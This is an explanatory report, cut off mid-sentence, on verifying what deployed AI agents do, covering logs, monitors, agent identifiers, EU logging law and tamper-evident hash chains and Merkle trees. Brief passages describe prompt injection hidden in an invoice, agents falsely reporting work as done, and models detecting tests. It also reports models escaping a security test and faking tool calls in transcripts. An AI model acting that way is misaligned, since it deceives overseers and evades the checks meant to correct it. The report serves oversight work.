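# Verifying what deployed AI systems do: logging, monitoring and transparency

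## What has to be verified, and by whom

Verifying a deployed AI system means establishing, from records and inspection, what the system did once it was in use. This has become more urgent as AI systems have moved from writing text to taking actions. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to act over many steps with little supervision. It might look up a record, send a message or change a database entry. When one of those actions goes wrong, someone has to find out what happened, and that person often doesn't run the system.

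Banks already use agents. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) cites BNY, an American bank where 20,000 employees are building them, and DBS in Singapore, where agents draft corporate credit assessments for about 1,500 employees.

In an invented example, a bank's agent answers customers' messages about their accounts. The bank licenses the underlying model from a developer, an organisation that trains AI models. The bank is the deployer, the organisation that puts an AI system to use, for itself or for customers. The agent can read account histories, refund fees of up to €50, block a card and prepare payments. An employee must approve any payment to a new recipient before the money moves. On a Tuesday evening, a customer asks the agent to refund a €40 card fee. On Thursday, the customer finds the refund and a €900 payment to a stranger's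 account.

The bank's deployed system includes more than the model. Hsu and colleagues identify a deployed system by its model and version, the surrounding software and settings, its tools, its access rights, where it runs, its accountable owner and when all this was in force. The same product poses a different risk with read-only access than with the right to release payments. Their scale of actions rates blocking a card as partly reversible and moving funds as irreversible.

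### Basic terms

A log is a record of events that a system writes automatically as they happen. One line of the agent's log might read "19:42, refund tool, account 5531, €40, completed." A transcript is the full record of one AI run, covering instructions, written reasoning, tool calls, results and outputs. Tuesday's transcript would hold the customer's message, the bank's standing instructions, the agent's notes on whether the fee qualified for a refund, and the reply.

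A monitor is a person, rule or model that reads activity, live or afterwards, and flags or blocks some of it. A rule that holds back every payment above €500 to a new recipient is a simple monitor. Coverage is the share of a system's activity that the records capture, or that a monitor reads. If an agent takes 10,000 actions in a day and the log holds 9,800 of them, the log's coverage is 98%. An employee who reads 100 of the 10,000 actions covers 1%.

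Hashes and digital signatures, two tools from cryptography, help protect records. A hash is a short fingerprint of data that changes if any part of the data changes. Under SHA-256, a common method, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3, so comparing hashes reveals even a change to one capital letter. A digital signature is a mark that only the holder of a secret key can make and that anyone can check. If an employee signs the approval of a payment, an auditor can confirm that the employee's key signed that amount and that recipient. Neither tool ensures that a record is true, because a false entry with a valid signature still passes the check.

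### Four claims

Suppose the bank tells the customer that its agent is safe and that a person approves every payment. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that nobody can check such a statement until it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed to check it, who writes those records, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The bank's reply specifies none of these. It also depends on four separate claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

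**Which system ran.** The bank believes the model it tested, with the €50 limit switched on, handled Tuesday's conversation. A settings file cannot confirm this, because it shows only what the agent could have done. Zhao asks for identifiers of the model, tools and controls to be recorded during the run, so that a checker can compare them with the versions the bank documented.

The log entry "payment tool called" proves little about what an agent did unless it includes the amount and the recipient. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the share of actions that are recorded from the amount of detail kept about each one. A log can include most actions but keep little detail about them. The events that led to an action also matter. For example, a rule might block a payment, the agent might reword the request, and an employee might then approve the second attempt.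 In a log of completed actions, that sequence would look the same as a routine payment.

To judge **whether an action was allowed**, the checker needs the rule as well as the record. One missing field can make the question impossible to answer, however many other events the log holds. In a hypothetical case from Zhao, an agent emails a document after a user clicks "confirm" in the chat window. The separate server that issues permissions holds no permission for that email, so the click does not count as approval under the firm's policy. Even when approvals are valid, Hsu and colleagues would no longer class an agent as working under human approval if the logs showed people accepting everything by reflex. Some rules, such as a duty to treat customers fairly, cannot be expressed as fields in a log.

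**The record has to be checked for completeness.** In another part of Zhao's case, the agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails, but the mail gateway, which the agent does not control, shows four. The agent may have acted outside its logged path, the log may be missing an entry, or a person may have used the same account. At the bank, the central ledger can provide the same kind of check as the gateway, since every payment must pass through it.

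Some verdicts require more complete records than others. One payment proven to lack approval refutes the claim that a person approves every payment. This holds even if half the agent's log is missing, provided that the record of approvals is complete. Supporting the claim requires evidence that no unapproved payment is missing from the records. Without that evidence, Zhao's verdict is "undecidable", and the auditor names the record that would have settled the matter. Even complete records do not establish what the approving employee understood or who is legally responsible.

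### Why tests before release do not settle the matter

The bank will have tested its agent before launch, but that is not enough, partly because the same system can behave differently when it repeats a task. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave models 507 simulated office tasks, 104 of them in staff IT support at an online bank, and ran each task 20 times. Claude Opus 5, the best performer, succeeded in 66.5% of single attempts but got only 47.5% of tasks right all 20 times. More than a quarter of its successes therefore came on tasks that it also failed at least once. Some agents also made the wrong change to a database and reported that the work was done, so a bank that read only its agent's replies would miss those failures.

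Conditions of use differ from test conditions as well. In the banking test that *Learning on the Job* (2026) builds on, a second model plays a customer with a hidden persona and goal, and the agent passes if the database ends in the expected state. Real customers bring situations that no test author wrote down. The system also changes, and *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) notes that tests before release cannot account for what deployers and users do later, such as training the model further or connecting it to new tools.

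Models can also sometimes tell that they are being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to sort transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The score is roughly the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and in each commercial family the newest model did best. Because the models were asked directly, these figures do not measure how often models notice tests unprompted, or whether they act on it.

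The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they suspect a test. *SayDo* (2026), a safety test for models that control robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the runs in which it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. Yet suspicion did not appear to influence outcomes systematically, and in one run the model noted that the setting was probably a test and carried out the hazardous instruction anyway. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites other work in which models' behaviour differed little when they remarked on being tested.

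A model may recognize a test without saying so, however, so its silence is weak reassurance. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports a UK AI Security Institute finding that Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time when asked afterwards, compared with 12.5% for its predecessor. Over the same change of model, unprompted remarks about being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue a verdict on a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often. Nobody has shown that recognizing a test distorts the results by any fixed amount, but test results alone cannot rule out distortion. Records from real use offer a way to look for it.

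### The state of the practice

Checking AI systems after release is a young practice, and the fullest survey of its difficulties comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on three workshops held in April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers. About 200 outside experts attended the workshops, along with staff from more than ten federal agencies. The report sorts the material from both sources by theme to show what practitioners find hard, but it does not measure how often monitoring fails.

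The report divides monitoring into six categories, each of which translates easily to the bank:

| Category | What the bank would ask |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the agent still refund the right fees after a model update? |
| Operational | Does the service stay up when thousands of customers write at once? |
| Human factors | Do customers understand the agent's replies and know that software wrote them? |
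| Security | Can a fraudster's message steer the agent into a payment? |
| Compliance | Does the agent keep to banking law and other binding rules? |
| Large-scale impacts | Across all customers, do some groups fare worse than others? |

None of the six is devoted to whether the record is complete. The report comes closest under operational monitoring, where it lists logs scattered across many machines as a barrier. More broadly, it finds that the field lacks trusted guidelines and standards for methods and tools. One workshop participant said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Others asked whether anyone had assessed the monitoring products on sale, and who should be doing the monitoring.

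### Who holds which information

That last question is hard partly because no single party sees everything. At the bank, the information might divide as follows.

| Party | Can normally see | Normally cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Training, test results, the model's internals | The bank's settings, and what happened to the customer's money |
| Deployer (the bank) | Instructions, messages, tool calls, approvals, the ledger | The model's internals, and changes that the developer does not announce |
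| Cloud host | Which machines ran, when, and how heavily | What the work was for, unless the bank discloses it |
| User (the customer) | Their own messages, the replies, their account statement | The agent's reasoning and internal steps |
| Affected third party (the stranger who received €900) | The effect on their own account | Whether an AI system was involved at all |
| Regulator | What the law lets it demand and the bank can produce | Anything that nobody recorded |

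Providers of outside tools, such as payment networks, see the requests that reach their own service. Their records are valuable because the agent does not write them.

The customer's complaint is about the deployer, which is also the party best placed to answer it. Chan and colleagues point out that the deployer runs the agent and so has access to its inputs and outputs, though it may choose not to store them, to protect its users' privacy. A developer may know little about how customers use its model unless deployers pass the information on, and Rao and colleagues found that this kind of sharing is still immature. Logs can contain personal data that the law forbids a company to share without consent, and companies have few incentives to report their own failures.

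Duties are only beginning to follow this division. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) proposes that developers build the logging tools and that deployers configure, protect and monitor the logs. The EU's AI Act requires that high-risk systems be able to log events automatically, but Zhao observes that it does not specify which records settle a given claim. Hsu and colleagues note that the model risk guidance US federal bank regulators issued in April 2026 does not cover agents.

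### Recording, monitoring and transparency

Recording preserves evidence of what a system did. Monitoring examines activity to catch problems, and transparency lets people outside the organisation see what the system does. The three are easy to confuse because they can use the same data, but each can exist without the others.

Chan and colleagues compare live monitoring with the filter in a messaging service, which can delete a harmful message without keeping a copy of the conversation. Some cloud companies offer business customers a similar arrangement, checking for abuse as it happens without retaining the text. Such a monitor might have stopped the €900 payment, but if it had missed the payment, the bank would have had no transcript to examine on Thursday. Live monitoring also misses problems that become visible only across weeks of activity or many accounts.

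A bank that keeps excellent logs but never reads them has the opposite problem. It can reconstruct the payment in detail once the customer complains, but by then the money is gone. If a bank records and monitors payments but discloses nothing, the customer has to take its word.

Publishing more does not make up for incomplete records. Even an honest yearly count of the agent's errors doesn't show what happened on one Tuesday evening, and it omits the errors that nobody logged. Publishing everything would harm the people whose accounts appear in the transcripts. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest matching access to need, which could mean summary statistics, records with names removed, or fully identifiable records. The customer has reason to see Tuesday's transcript, a regulator may need records of every payment to a new recipient that month, and the public might need only the number of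 unapproved payments.

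## Deciding what to record and whose action it was

On Thursday, the bank can produce only the records that its systems stored on Tuesday. It has to decide what to record before launch, when nobody knows which conversation will end in a complaint. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) catalogues the technical ways companies fall short of the EU's AI Act, and traces logging failures mostly to design decisions made before a system goes into use, such as which fields a log entry contains.

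The bank has to decide which events to record, how much detail to include, how long to keep the records, and who may read them. It also has to make sure each entry identifies a particular agent and someone responsible for it.

### Which events to record

A single run leaves several kinds of evidence, and they answer different questions later.

| Record | Question it answers | What the bank loses without it |
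|---|---|---|
| Inputs: messages, standing instructions, documents the agent read | What did the customer ask for, and did any other text steer the agent? | The means to tell an attack from a mistake |
| Outputs: the agent's replies | What did the agent tell the customer? | The comparison between what the agent reported and what it did |
| Written reasoning | What did the agent write down before it acted? | Leads on why it acted |
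| Tool calls and their results | What did the agent do, with which amounts and recipients? | The action itself |
| Network traffic | Did the system contact anything outside its listed tools? | Any sign of actions that bypassed the log |
| Human approvals and refusals | Who allowed the action, and what did they see? | Proof that a person decided |
| Model version and settings | Which system acted, and under which limits? | The link between the tested system and the one in use |

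If the bank could keep only one of these, it should keep the tool calls, because the agent moves money through them. Each entry needs the reply as well as the request, because the request alone doesn't show whether the ledger accepted or rejected the payment.

The recorded inputs have to include everything the model received, which is usually much more than the customer typed. Suppose the customer had attached an invoice on which someone had hidden an instruction, in white text, to pay €900 to the stranger. Hiding instructions in material that an agent will read is called prompt injection. Unless the log includes the invoice, an investigator can't find the instruction and will see no apparent reason for the payment.

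A model's written reasoning is weaker evidence than its tool calls. It can leave out factors that influenced the model's action, and some developers provide only a summary of it. An investigator can use the reasoning as a lead and then check it against the tool calls.

Network traffic matters most when an agent can write and run its own programs. Such a program can contact an outside address without calling any tool on the bank's list, so the contact doesn't appear in the tool log. Equipment at the edge of the bank's network would still record the address, the time and the amount of data, although encryption usually hides the content.

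A record of human approval needs more than a "yes" and a time. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, says that companies often offer an organisation chart as proof of oversight. It recommends instead documenting the named reviewer, the reviewer's authority, the events that trigger a review, the escalation route, and what happens when the system behaves abnormally. The bank should also store what the employee saw. If the screen showed "saved recipient" for a new recipient, the employee approved a different payment from the one that went out. Storing when each request appeared would show whether employees typically approve payments within two seconds.

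Versions are easy to get wrong because developers often offer a general model name that always leads to the newest version. If the bank logs only that name, entries from before and after an update look the same. The bank needs to record the exact version that answered, along with the version of its own instructions, the list of tools and the limits in force. For organisations that train their own models, appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* recommends also giving each dataset and training run a unique identifier. An investigator can then trace unwanted behaviour to the data behind it.

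### How much detail, and what it costs

Chan and colleagues describe records ranging from summaries or samples of an agent's behaviour to a complete log, and suggest collecting more detail for riskier activities. The bank might keep everything from runs that touch payments and only summaries of questions about opening hours. Since it cannot tell in advance which runs will lead to a payment, it would have to record every run in full and later reduce the harmless ones to summaries.

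Sampling saves more space but rarely helps with complaints. If the bank stores 1% of its runs, there is a 1% chance that it kept Tuesday's. The bank can use a sample to estimate how often the agent makes mistakes, but Driouich and colleagues count a log based only on samples as a compliance gap.

Storage rarely limits how much text can be recorded. Suppose the bank's agent carries out 10,000 runs a day, with 200 steps per run and 5 kilobytes of text per step. That makes 2 million steps and 10 gigabytes a day, or about 1.8 terabytes over six months. At an assumed price of 2 cents per gigabyte per month, storing that much costs about $36 a month. Backups, search tools and security add to the cost, and having people or models read the records can cost far more.

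Careless design can multiply the volume of logs. Many agents send the model the whole conversation so far at every step. If the logging software saves each request in full, it stores the first step of a 200-step run 200 times, the second 199 times, and so on. The run then takes up about 100 megabytes instead of 1.

| What the bank stores | Per day | Over six months |
|---|---|---|
| Each step once, in full | 10 gigabytes | 1.8 terabytes |
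| The whole conversation again at every step | 1 terabyte | 180 terabytes |
| A 32-byte hash of each step | 64 megabytes | 12 gigabytes |

Storing only hashes is by far the cheapest option, but nobody can recover a conversation from its hashes. They are useful when someone else has a copy. If the customer saved the chat, the bank can hash that copy and compare the result with the stored hash. If nobody saved it, the hash shows only that some text existed.

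Hashes can also reveal the content they are meant to hide. A refund between one cent and €50 has only 5,000 possible values, so anyone who obtains the hash of an entry containing just the amount can hash all 5,000 and find the match. Adding a long, secret random number to each entry before hashing it prevents this. A sensible compromise is to keep the full content for a limited period and the hashes for longer.

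### How long, and for whom

How long the bank needs the content depends on how long harm takes to discover. The customer noticed the €900 payment within two days, but other harms can take years to notice. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that hires staff and learns from how its recruits perform. Any bias in its choices might be visible only across many hires at many companies. Logs may therefore have to be kept after the agent that produced them is gone. If a user shuts down one agent and starts another with the same memory and purpose, an investigator may need to combine their logs and treat them as one agent.

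Commercial practice is often the opposite. The cloud services that check for abuse live, for example, do not retain the text, though some keep a short-term log. Chan and colleagues cite a Google arrangement that held logs for 72 hours. Under that arrangement, the supplier's copy of a conversation from 19:42 on Tuesday would be deleted on Friday evening, so a customer who waited for the monthly statement before complaining would be too late.

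Finally, the bank can limit how many records each reader can reach, as well as how much detail they see. Chan and colleagues distinguish full access, access through approved searches, and access to specified records on request, for which the reader must give a compelling reason. A fraud investigator might need to search all payments to one account, while an engineer fixing the refund tool could work from a few named runs. Chan and colleagues' example of wider access is the US regulator of derivatives markets, which collects identifying details of traders above a set volume so that it can add up their positions across brokers. Long retention and wide access both expose more of the customers' personal data, and data protection law may require the bank to delete some of it sooner.

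### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act sets minimum logging duties only for systems it classes as high-risk. It does not mention agents by name, but Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* explains that the classification depends on what the system does. An agent that scores credit applications or filters CVs would normally count as high-risk, while one that only answers questions and refunds card fees probably would not.

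The Act divides its duties between providers and deployers. A provider is an organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A bank that builds an agent on a licensed model can therefore be both provider and deployer, while the company that trained the model has separate obligations.

Three articles contain the main duties.

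**Article 12** covers what the system must be able to do. As European Commission's *Article 12* sets out, a high-risk system must technically allow the automatic recording of events throughout its lifetime. The events must be relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification;
- supporting the provider's monitoring of the system once it is on the market;
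- allowing deployers to monitor the system's operation.

Article 19, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires providers to keep the automatic logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, can set different rules.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same six-month minimum for deployers. Financial institutions that are subject to EU requirements on internal governance must keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires, so a bank has to check those rules too.

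The Act leaves most of the detail open. Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, which identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. Driouich and colleagues treat a longer list as mandatory for high-risk systems in general, including a system identifier, a timestamp, a reference to the input, the output and the operator. Their list is sensible, but Article 12 does not contain it.

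A log of error counts might serve all three purposes without helping the bank's customer. The retention duties also cover only logs under an organisation's control, so they may not cover records held by a model supplier. Article 12 also does not expressly require logs to be protected against alteration.

None of these duties applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* records final approval of a postponement on 29 June 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July and published on 24 July, made the postponement law. Articles 12, 19 and 26 will apply from **2 December 2027** to the Annex III uses and from **2 August 2028** to high-risk AI in products such as lifts and medical devices. The preamble gives the late arrival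 of technical standards as one reason for the change.

A further rule exempts many existing systems. If a high-risk system is on the market or in service before its compliance date, the duties apply only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A bank that launches a credit-scoring agent in November 2027 and leaves its design alone could therefore stay outside the logging rules. Frequent updates make that less likely for agents, although whether a new model version counts as a significant design change may be disputed.

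### Standards for the contents of a log

Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail that the Act omits. Once the European Commission publishes a reference to a European standard in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow the standard are presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reported on 2 December that the first such standard for the AI Act covers quality management. The Commission has not yet published a reference to a logging standard.

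Two standards are in draft. The European one, prEN 18229-1, is the *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), which the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC released for comment in May 2026. Its table of contents follows the Act closely, with separate clauses on events that point to hazardous situations, suggest a substantial modification, support monitoring on the market, or help deployers. Another clause covers continually reassessing which events to record, which suits agents that gain new tools after launch.

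The other draft, ISO/IEC 24970, is international. Smith (2026) reports in *Two standards, one architecture* that a ballot on it ran from November 2025 to February 2026 and that it had reached the final-draft stage by June. Smith explains that it contains the technical specification, which the European draft connects to the law.

VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), from a German engineering association, summarises an earlier version of the international draft. Under that version, routine operation, automated checks and human intervention all trigger logging. When something fails, the log should show the failed operation, any retries, the fallback, whether the system notified the user, and how it recovered. At the bank, the log would show a blocked payment followed by a second attempt. The draft includes a sample data structure in an annex but prescribes no fixed format, so two companies could follow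 it and produce logs that an auditor cannot easily combine.

The European draft could be published quickly. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that allows an AI standard to skip the formal vote if it receives a positive response at the comment stage. The committee then deals with the comments in the next version, so the first edition may contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

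Software engineers have been developing their own common formats. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes shared names for the fields in software logs and has extended them to AI models and agents. Under its conventions, each step in a run has a number and records the number of the step that started it, so a reader can rebuild the order of events. Separate fields record the model requested and the model that answered, which deals with the problem of general model names.

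Because the content of messages and tool calls may be sensitive, the conventions leave it out unless the deployer chooses to record it. A bank could therefore install a standard logging tool, collect thousands of entries and still have no record of who received the €900. In early 2026, the project still marked the AI conventions as under development, so the field names could change.

### Linking an action to an agent and a person

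A detailed log entry is of limited use if it records only that "the payment service" acted, because dozens of agents and employees may use that service. Chan and colleagues proposed agent identifiers in 2024 as one of three measures for making agents visible, alongside live monitoring and activity logs. An identifier indicates whether an AI agent took part in an interaction and, in more specific forms, which one.

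The designer first decides what to attach the identifier to. An image can carry a watermark (a hidden pattern in the picture), and a request to a website can carry a line of text in its header (the part that describes the request). Not everything may need an identifier, and Chan and colleagues suggest concentrating on significant outputs, such as purchases or requests for computing power above a certain amount.

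The designer then decides who can see the identifier and how specific it is. The €900 payment could carry an identifier visible only to the bank, or one that the recipient's bank can read too. It could be as general as "an AI agent made this payment", which helps with statistics, or as specific as "refund agent, instance 17", which helps with an investigation.

An identifier can also lead to an agent card, a document describing the agent. In Chan and colleagues' version, the card might cover the underlying model and its test results, past incidents, this agent's tools and permissions, and the people and companies behind it. A regulator who received reports of a scam could trace the payment to the card and then to the deployer. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, released in 2025 to let agents from different companies work together, also uses agent cards, but these describe what an agent can do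 and how to connect to it, and they don't have to include test results or incidents.

#### From the agent to the person responsible

A name on its own proves little, because any software can claim to be instance 17. A delegated credential provides better evidence. It is a digitally signed statement that one party may act for another, within set limits and for a set time. At the bank, it could work like this:

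1. The customer logs in and asks for help with a card fee. The bank's login service checks the customer's identity.
2. The login service issues a credential to the agent. It names the customer as the person the agent acts for and instance 17 as the actor, and it allows refunds of up to €50 on account 5531 for the next 20 minutes.
3. The agent presents the credential with its refund request. The refund service checks the signature, the limit and the expiry time, and it records both names with the refund.
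4. For the €900 payment, the refund credential is not enough. The payment service demands a second one, which the bank issues only after a named employee approves that amount and that recipient.

With this arrangement, the payment record would immediately narrow the inquiry. If the record includes an employee's name, the investigator can ask what that person saw and whether someone else had access to the account. If it includes no name, the payment service accepted a request it should have refused.

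The parts for such a system already exist. OAuth, the technology behind many "allow this app to access your account" screens, lets a person grant software limited access without handing over a password. A 2020 extension for exchanging credentials has separate fields for the person and the software acting for them, and it can list earlier actors in a chain. Of these actors, services are allowed to consider only the current one when deciding whether to grant access. The earlier ones are listed for whoever reads the record later.

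Official guidance is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents. The centre asked how organisations could apply existing standards, including OAuth, to identify agents, limit their access and tie their actions to the people who delegated them. It proposed a demonstration project and imposed no requirements.

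#### How a website recognises an agent

Delegated credentials work well inside one bank, where every service trusts the same login system. A website and the operator of an unknown agent that visits it have no such shared system. Traditionally, automated visitors have identified themselves with a line of text, which anyone can copy.

Signed requests are a stronger method. The operator creates a pair of keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other on its own website. The agent's software uses the secret key to sign each request, including the address of the site it is visiting and an expiry time. The site then fetches the public key and checks the signature. A valid signature is good evidence that the request came from a system holding that operator's key, and the site can then admit, restrict or refuse the agent. Because the signature covers the address, a dishonest site cannot reuse the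 request elsewhere.

This method, called Web Bot Auth, builds on a 2024 internet standard for signing web requests. The internet company Cloudflare supports it, and OpenAI adopted signed requests for its ChatGPT agent in 2025. The signature identifies the operator, but it doesn't necessarily identify the user who gave the instructions. An investigator needs the operator's logs to find that person.

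A missing signature proves very little, since the request could come from a person or an unsigned agent. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that anyone can also run a downloadable model on their own hardware, with no deployer to attach an identifier. Cloud companies might notice very large operations of this kind but could miss small ones. Some proposals would go further and require public registration of AI systems.

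By the end of 2026, identifiers exist mainly as voluntary technical tools, while the law requires logs from a set date. Article 12 does not require a general-purpose identifier that would follow an agent from one company's records to another's.

### How records fail

Many failures happen without an attacker. Driouich and colleagues describe logs that lack any link to the system's version, which prevents anyone from reproducing the behaviour. Suppose the bank changed its agent's instructions on Tuesday afternoon and changed them back on Wednesday. If Tuesday's entries have no version number, investigators on Thursday will examine the wrong instructions and may conclude that the agent could not have made the payment. The bank can prevent this by having the system record the version with every run, instead of relying on a separate list of changes that someone has to keep up to date.

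Records can also be complete but split among the bank, the model's developer and the payment network. Each company uses its own reference numbers, and their clocks may differ by several seconds. If the customer made two similar payments that evening, matching the records requires guessing. A shared run number sent with every request makes matching simple, but each company has to agree to store it.

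Contracts can make the split worse. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to study what a company needs to show when it builds a recruitment system on someone else's model. They find that the company that builds the finished system is legally responsible for it, while the model's supplier holds some of the technical information needed to prove compliance. A bank in that position should get the supplier to agree to provide version numbers, notice of changes and access to relevant logs before it signs, because it will have less leverage after an incident.

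If an agent and six employees share an account, the ledger can show that the account sent €900 but not who used it. Investigators could compare shift rosters and computer addresses, though neither would be conclusive if an employee was working at the time. Giving each agent its own account solves most of the problem. If 50 copies of the agent run at once, each copy also needs its own number, or the bank will know that the agent made a payment but not which conversation led to it.

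Sub-agents are harder to trace. An agent may start other agents to handle parts of a task, and Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that there was no established method for detecting when it had done so. For example, the bank's agent might start one helper to check the fee and another to look up the recipient, and the second helper might start a third to prepare the payment. If they all use the first agent's credential, the log attributes every action to the first agent. If the third helper uses a new credential with no reference to the helper that started it, the bank cannot connect the payment to the customer's request.

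The bank can require every helper to exchange its parent's credential for a new one with the same or narrower permissions. The new credential would identify the helper, its parent and the principal (the person or organisation for whom the whole chain acts). The payment service would reject any request that lacked this information. An employee who stops the first agent in an emergency also has to stop every helper it started, and the same records would help find them.

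## Making records hard to alter or leave out

The bank that has to explain the €900 payment also keeps the log of it. The bank's administrators can edit that log, and so can an intruder who takes over the server. The agent may also be able to edit it if it runs on the same machine with the same access rights. A customer reading the log on Thursday can't tell from the text alone whether it still matches what the system wrote on Tuesday.

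False records have already turned up in a real incident. In July 2026, OpenAI models got out of an isolated security test and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) reports that an independent review of the incident found faked tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts it examined.

A tamper-evident log lets a checker detect later changes or deletions, provided the checker holds something that whoever edited the log could not reach. It can't prevent the edits themselves.

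### Signatures and chains

The simplest protection is to sign each entry. The signing key has to be out of the agent's reach, or the agent could sign false entries. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026), a proposed design for investigating groups of agents, puts the key in a sealed-off part of the processor, where a separate recording program uses it. That program takes no instructions from the content it records.

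An intruder who takes over the whole logging machine may get the key as well. To protect earlier entries, the machine can replace the key after every entry and overwrite the old one. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes Nitro, a system that does this while recording the requests programs make to the operating system. An auditor who knows the starting secret can work out every later key, but an intruder can't work backwards from a later key to an earlier one. Someone who breaks in at 20:00 can write false entries from then on but can't forge a new version of the entry from 19:42.

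Signing entries one by one still leaves deletion open. If an administrator removes the whole €900 entry, every remaining signature is valid.

A hash chain helps reveal altered or deleted log entries because each entry includes the hash of the one before it. Suppose the sixth entry in a conversation's log is a request to pay €900. If an administrator changes the amount to €90, the hash of entry 6 no longer matches the hash stored in entry 7. Deleting entry 6 also causes a mismatch.

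An administrator who also controls the signing key can get round this by rebuilding the chain from entry 6 onwards. The new chain would pass every check unless someone outside the administrator's control already had a copy of a later hash from the original chain. Such a copy, called a checkpoint, takes up 32 bytes and would expose a change to any earlier entry, so the bank could send one to its auditor every hour.

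An attacker can still cut entries written since the last checkpoint off the end of the log without breaking the chain. An older system, KennyLoggings, made this easier by storing its integrity tags in readable form beside the entries. An attacker could delete the latest entries and put an earlier tag back as the current one. Nitro prevents this by encrypting the tags it stores.

### A tree of hashes

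Hash chains are slow to check because an auditor confirming one early entry in a log of a million may need the hashes of all the later entries, or about 32 megabytes. Many tamper-evident logs therefore use a Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle. The software hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash remains, called the root. The root stands for the whole log because changing any entry changes the root.

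For the eight entries from Tuesday, the tree looks like this:

```
                    root
             /                \
         H1-4                  H5-8
        /    \                /    \
    H1-2      H3-4        H5-6      H7-8
    /  \      /  \        /  \      /  \
  H1    H2  H3    H4    H5    H6  H7    H8
```

H6 is the hash of entry 6, and H5-6 is the hash of H5 and H6 joined together.

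An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log. Suppose a regulator has the root and a copy of entry 6. The bank sends three hashes: H5, H7-8 and H1-4. The regulator then makes four calculations:

1. Hash entry 6 to get H6.
2. Join H5 and H6, and hash them to get H5-6.
3. Join H5-6 and H7-8, and hash them to get H5-8.
4. Join H1-4 and H5-8, and hash them to get the root.

If the result matches the root the regulator already had, entry 6 is in the log exactly as the bank presented it. The regulator never sees the other seven entries. If the bank had changed the amount, the first calculation would have given a different result, and no known method could find substitute hashes that produce the same root.

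*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) specifies how to build these trees for public logs of the certificates that identify websites. It requires one byte to be added in front of each entry before hashing, and a different byte in front of each pair of hashes. Without this difference, someone could join H5 and H6 and pass the result off as a log entry.

A consistency proof shows that a newer log extends an older one. Suppose the auditor saved the root when the log had six entries. That root was the hash of H1-4 and H5-6. The log now has eight entries, and the bank sends H1-4, H5-6 and H7-8. The auditor hashes H1-4 with H5-6, which should give the saved root. Hashing H5-6 with H7-8 gives H5-8, and hashing H1-4 with H5-8 should give the new root. If both roots match, the bank has added entries without changing the first six.

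Inclusion proofs stay short because doubling the log adds only one hash:

| Entries in the log | Hashes in an inclusion proof | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 96 bytes |
| 1,048,576 | 20 | 640 bytes |
| 365 million (the bank's steps over six months) | 29 | 928 bytes |

A consistency proof needs at most one hash more than the figure in the table.

### Split views and witnesses

Both kinds of proof start from a root, so they help only if everyone has the same root. A dishonest bank could keep two versions of its log. The customer already knows about the €900 payment, so the bank shows the customer a version that includes it and gives the regulator one that doesn't. Both versions have valid signatures, roots and proofs. This is a split view, and Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that it defeats the checks in their specification. They leave the remedy to other work and conclude that users have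 to treat each log as a trusted third party.

The usual remedy is a witness, an independent party that signs the current state of a log so that its keeper cannot show different versions to different people. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get a Witness Network* explains the central rule, which is that a witness signs a new checkpoint only after verifying that it is consistent with those it signed before. At the bank, it would work as follows:

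1. Every few minutes, the bank sends the witness its latest root, the number of entries and a consistency proof.
2. The witness checks that the new log extends the one it last signed. If it does, the witness adds its signature.
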